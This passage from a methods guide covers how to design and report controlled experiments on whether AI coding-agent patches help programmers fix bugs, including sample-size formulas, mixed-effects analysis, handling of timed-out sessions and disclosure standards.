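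Whether there is an interaction can also depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose a patch raises success from 40% to 60% in plain files and from 70% to 84% in the agent's screen. The patch adds fewer percentage points in the screen (14 against 20), but it multiplies the odds of success by 2.25 in both cases. Researchers should therefore choose the scale in advance. Percentage points are easier to use for a decision because they translate directly into the number of bugs fixed.

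### How many people?

The sample size depends on the smallest effect the researchers want to be able to detect. In *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids*, 48% of submissions were correct when people knew the faulty method, and 71% when they had a good patch. To detect a rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂, each arm needs this many independent observations:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

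The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, which is the chance of a significant result if the effect is real. For 48% and 71%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4555 / 0.0529, or about 68.

Two bugs attempted by one person are not independent. If the correlation between one person's two results is 0.3, the researchers need 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 times as many observations. That makes 88 observations, or about 45 people, per arm. Smaller effects raise the number quickly:

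| Rise in success | Independent observations per arm | People per arm, two bugs each | People in five arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% to 71% | 68 | 45 | 225 |
| 48% to 63% | 169 | 110 | 550 |
| 48% to 58% | 388 | 253 | 1,265 |
| 48% to 53% | 1,566 | 1,018 | 5,090 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many people. This is a serious problem for the ladder, because its steps divide up the tool's total effect. An experiment large enough to detect the total effect can be far too small to detect the effect of each step. If a tool adds 23 points in four equal steps, each step adds less than six points, and detecting it would take nearly 770 people per arm.

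Published experiments are much smaller. Chou and colleagues had eight people per group, and Cambronero and colleagues had six. With eight people per group and one bug each, the formula gives 80% power only for differences as large as 20% versus 78%. The experiment in the first row of the table is demanding but affordable. It would take 300 hours of working time and cost $45,000 at the $150 an hour METR paid in its first trial.

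Having each person work in two arms, on different bugs, reduces the number of people needed more than giving each person extra bugs does. With four bugs each instead of two, the first row needs 33 people per arm instead of 45, but the sessions are twice as long. If each person works in two arms, comparing those arms takes about 48 people in total instead of 90. *CentaurEval* has participants work under several conditions and counterbalances the order, on the grounds that order has little effect on experts. But even an expert who has just seen the agent make a mistake may distrust its next patch.

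The bugs are a sample too. If the effect of a patch varies between bugs with a standard deviation of 20 points, a study with only two bugs would have a standard error of 14 points from the choice of bugs alone, however many people took part. To detect a 23-point effect with 80% power, the total standard error has to be about 8 points. If the variation between participants already contributes that much, the choice of bugs adds to it and lowers the power. With twelve bugs, their choice contributes a standard error of 6 points and the power falls to about 63%. With 24 bugs, the power would be about 71%. Adding bugs takes more preparation but no more participants, so it is worth using more than a handful.

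If the agent is very good, people with its patches will have success rates close to 100%, so a better interface can't add much. Detecting a rise from 92% to 97% takes about 210 people per arm. To avoid this, the researchers can choose harder bugs, or include more wrong patches and reweight the results.

### An analysis fixed in advance

Five arms make ten possible pairs. If there were no real effects and the researchers tested every pair at the 5% level, they would find at least one "significant" difference about 29% of the time. They can avoid much of this problem with planned contrasts, which means choosing the comparisons before the experiment, here the four steps of the ladder, and testing only those. The simplest correction for four tests is to divide the 5% threshold by four, which raises the required sample by about 42%. Alternatively, the researchers can keep the sample smaller by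 naming one contrast, such as Y₂ − Y₁, as the main one, testing it at 5%, and treating the others as supporting evidence.

To estimate the contrasts, the researchers can use a mixed-effects model, which allows for differences between people and between bugs:

log odds of a correct fix = arm + person + bug

The arm term measures the differences the experiment is designed to test. The person term accounts for some people being better at fixing bugs in general, so that the analysis doesn't treat one person's two results as independent. The bug term likewise accounts for some bugs being harder than others. Because a patch can help with one bug and not another, the model should also let the effect of each arm vary from bug to bug. The model gives its results as odds, which the researchers should convert back into percentage points.

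The number of observations can be misleading without such terms. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, tested language models as code reviewers on 533 benchmark pairs of correct and faulty programs. The pairs covered only 91 tasks, so one wrong label could count against the same model several times. Farrag therefore calculated uncertainty by task rather than by pair.

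Farrag's replication is also a good example of a plan fixed in advance, although its subjects were AI models. Before the main run, Farrag froze the design and the analysis scripts and set five percentage points as the smallest change that would matter in practice. Asking the models for an explanation and a fix, instead of only a verdict, made them reject 5.4 percentage points more of the correct programs. The effect was real, but its confidence interval included five points, so it might be too small to matter. Farrag dated and explained every later change to the plan, and acknowledged that the frozen plan misquoted a result from the original study.

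Researchers also need a margin of this kind to show that something makes no difference, because a non-significant result can't show that. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than the margin. Suppose patches add nothing and the researchers want to rule out an effect of more than ten percentage points in either direction. With a success rate of 48%, they would need about 279 people per arm.

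Time limits need a rule too. Liang and colleagues gave people 30 minutes per bug and counted unfinished sessions as failures, which works well for success rates. For time, an unfinished session is censored, meaning that the researcher knows only that the fix would have taken longer than the limit. Suppose that five people without a patch would need 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 minutes, and five people with one would need 8, 16, 24, 32 and 40. The patch saves 20% of the time. With a limit of 35 minutes, two people in the first group and one in the second don't finish:

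| How the researcher treats unfinished sessions | Without a patch | With a patch | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 20 | 20 | None |
| Records them as 35 minutes | 26 | 23 | 12% |
| Uses the median of all five | 30 | 24 | 20% |

The median works here because more than half of each group finished. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for studies that end while some patients are still alive, makes fuller use of the censored times. But the researcher shouldn't treat someone who submits a wrong fix after five minutes like someone who ran out of time, because that person has stopped work and will never submit a right one. A simple solution is to plot the share of each arm that has submitted a correct fix by each minute, counting people with wrong fixes in the total.

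Finally, the researchers should analyse everyone in the arm to which they were assigned, even people who ignored what they were given. Suppose 9 of the 45 people in the plain-patch arm never open the patch because they are confident they don't need it. Eight of those nine fix the bug, as do 24 of the other 36, so the arm's success rate is 71%. Excluding the nine would lower the rate to 67% and make the comparison unfair, because the informed arm would still include its own confident people. People who quit should also stay in the analysis, normally as failures, and the researchers should report how many quit in each arm.

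### What to disclose

Two sets of rules cover most of what a reader needs. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, deal with the AI. They last revised their eight guidelines in June 2026. ACM SIGSOFT's *Empirical Standards for Software Engineering* deal with the rest of the experiment. SIGSOFT is the software engineering group of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists. Both separate what is required from what is merely desirable. For the five-arm experiment, a report should include:

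- **The tool.** Baltes and colleagues require the exact version of the model or tool, the settings and the date of the study. Researchers must also describe the software around the model, including any instruction files and the tools the agent could use.
- **The prompts.** In a controlled experiment, researchers must publish the exact prompts for all conditions. For the live arm, they should also say how they collected and analysed the prompts that participants wrote, and how often people accepted or modified the agent's changes.
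- **Waiting time.** Researchers must report how long the tool took to respond if this could affect participants. In the live arm it could, since a slow day for the company's servers would make the tool look worse.
- **What each arm knew.** The rules for experiments with people, which accompany ACM SIGSOFT's *The General Standard*, require a description of outside influences and how the researchers controlled them. Here that means publishing the information sheets.
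- **The sample.** Researchers must justify its size, describe the participants and explain how they assigned them, including how they generated the random numbers.
- **The results.** Every effect needs a confidence interval. ACM SIGSOFT lists preregistration (publishing the plan beforehand), checks that participants noticed the treatment, and an account of departures from the plan as desirable, not essential.

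ACM SIGSOFT also tells reviewers not to complain that a study has too few participants unless a power analysis supports the complaint. This protects small studies from arbitrary minimums, but it makes the power analysis important for both authors and critics.

The grading tests also need checking. Farrag found that the published tests for one widely used set of Python tasks defined their checks but never ran them, so wrong programs could pass. Running the tests on the twelve unrepaired programs, all of which should fail, would reveal such a fault in minutes.

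Disclosure doesn't guarantee that anyone can repeat the work. Baltes and colleagues cite a review of 85 papers on language models from two leading software engineering conferences in 2024. Eighteen had used OpenAI's models and published their materials. Only five of those 18 had materials complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make a study repeatable, because the same request can still produce different output. In the five-arm design, another team could repeat the first three arms from the archive, and the fourth if it still had the agent's screen, but it could not repeat the live arm exactly.

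For this reason, Baltes and colleagues recommend including a model whose weights anyone can download, though they accept that this may be impractical in experiments with people. A sixth arm with such a model would need another 45 participants. Researchers could instead run the model on the same twelve bugs and grade its patches without recruiting anyone else. This would give later teams a fixed baseline for the agent's patches, though not for how people used them.
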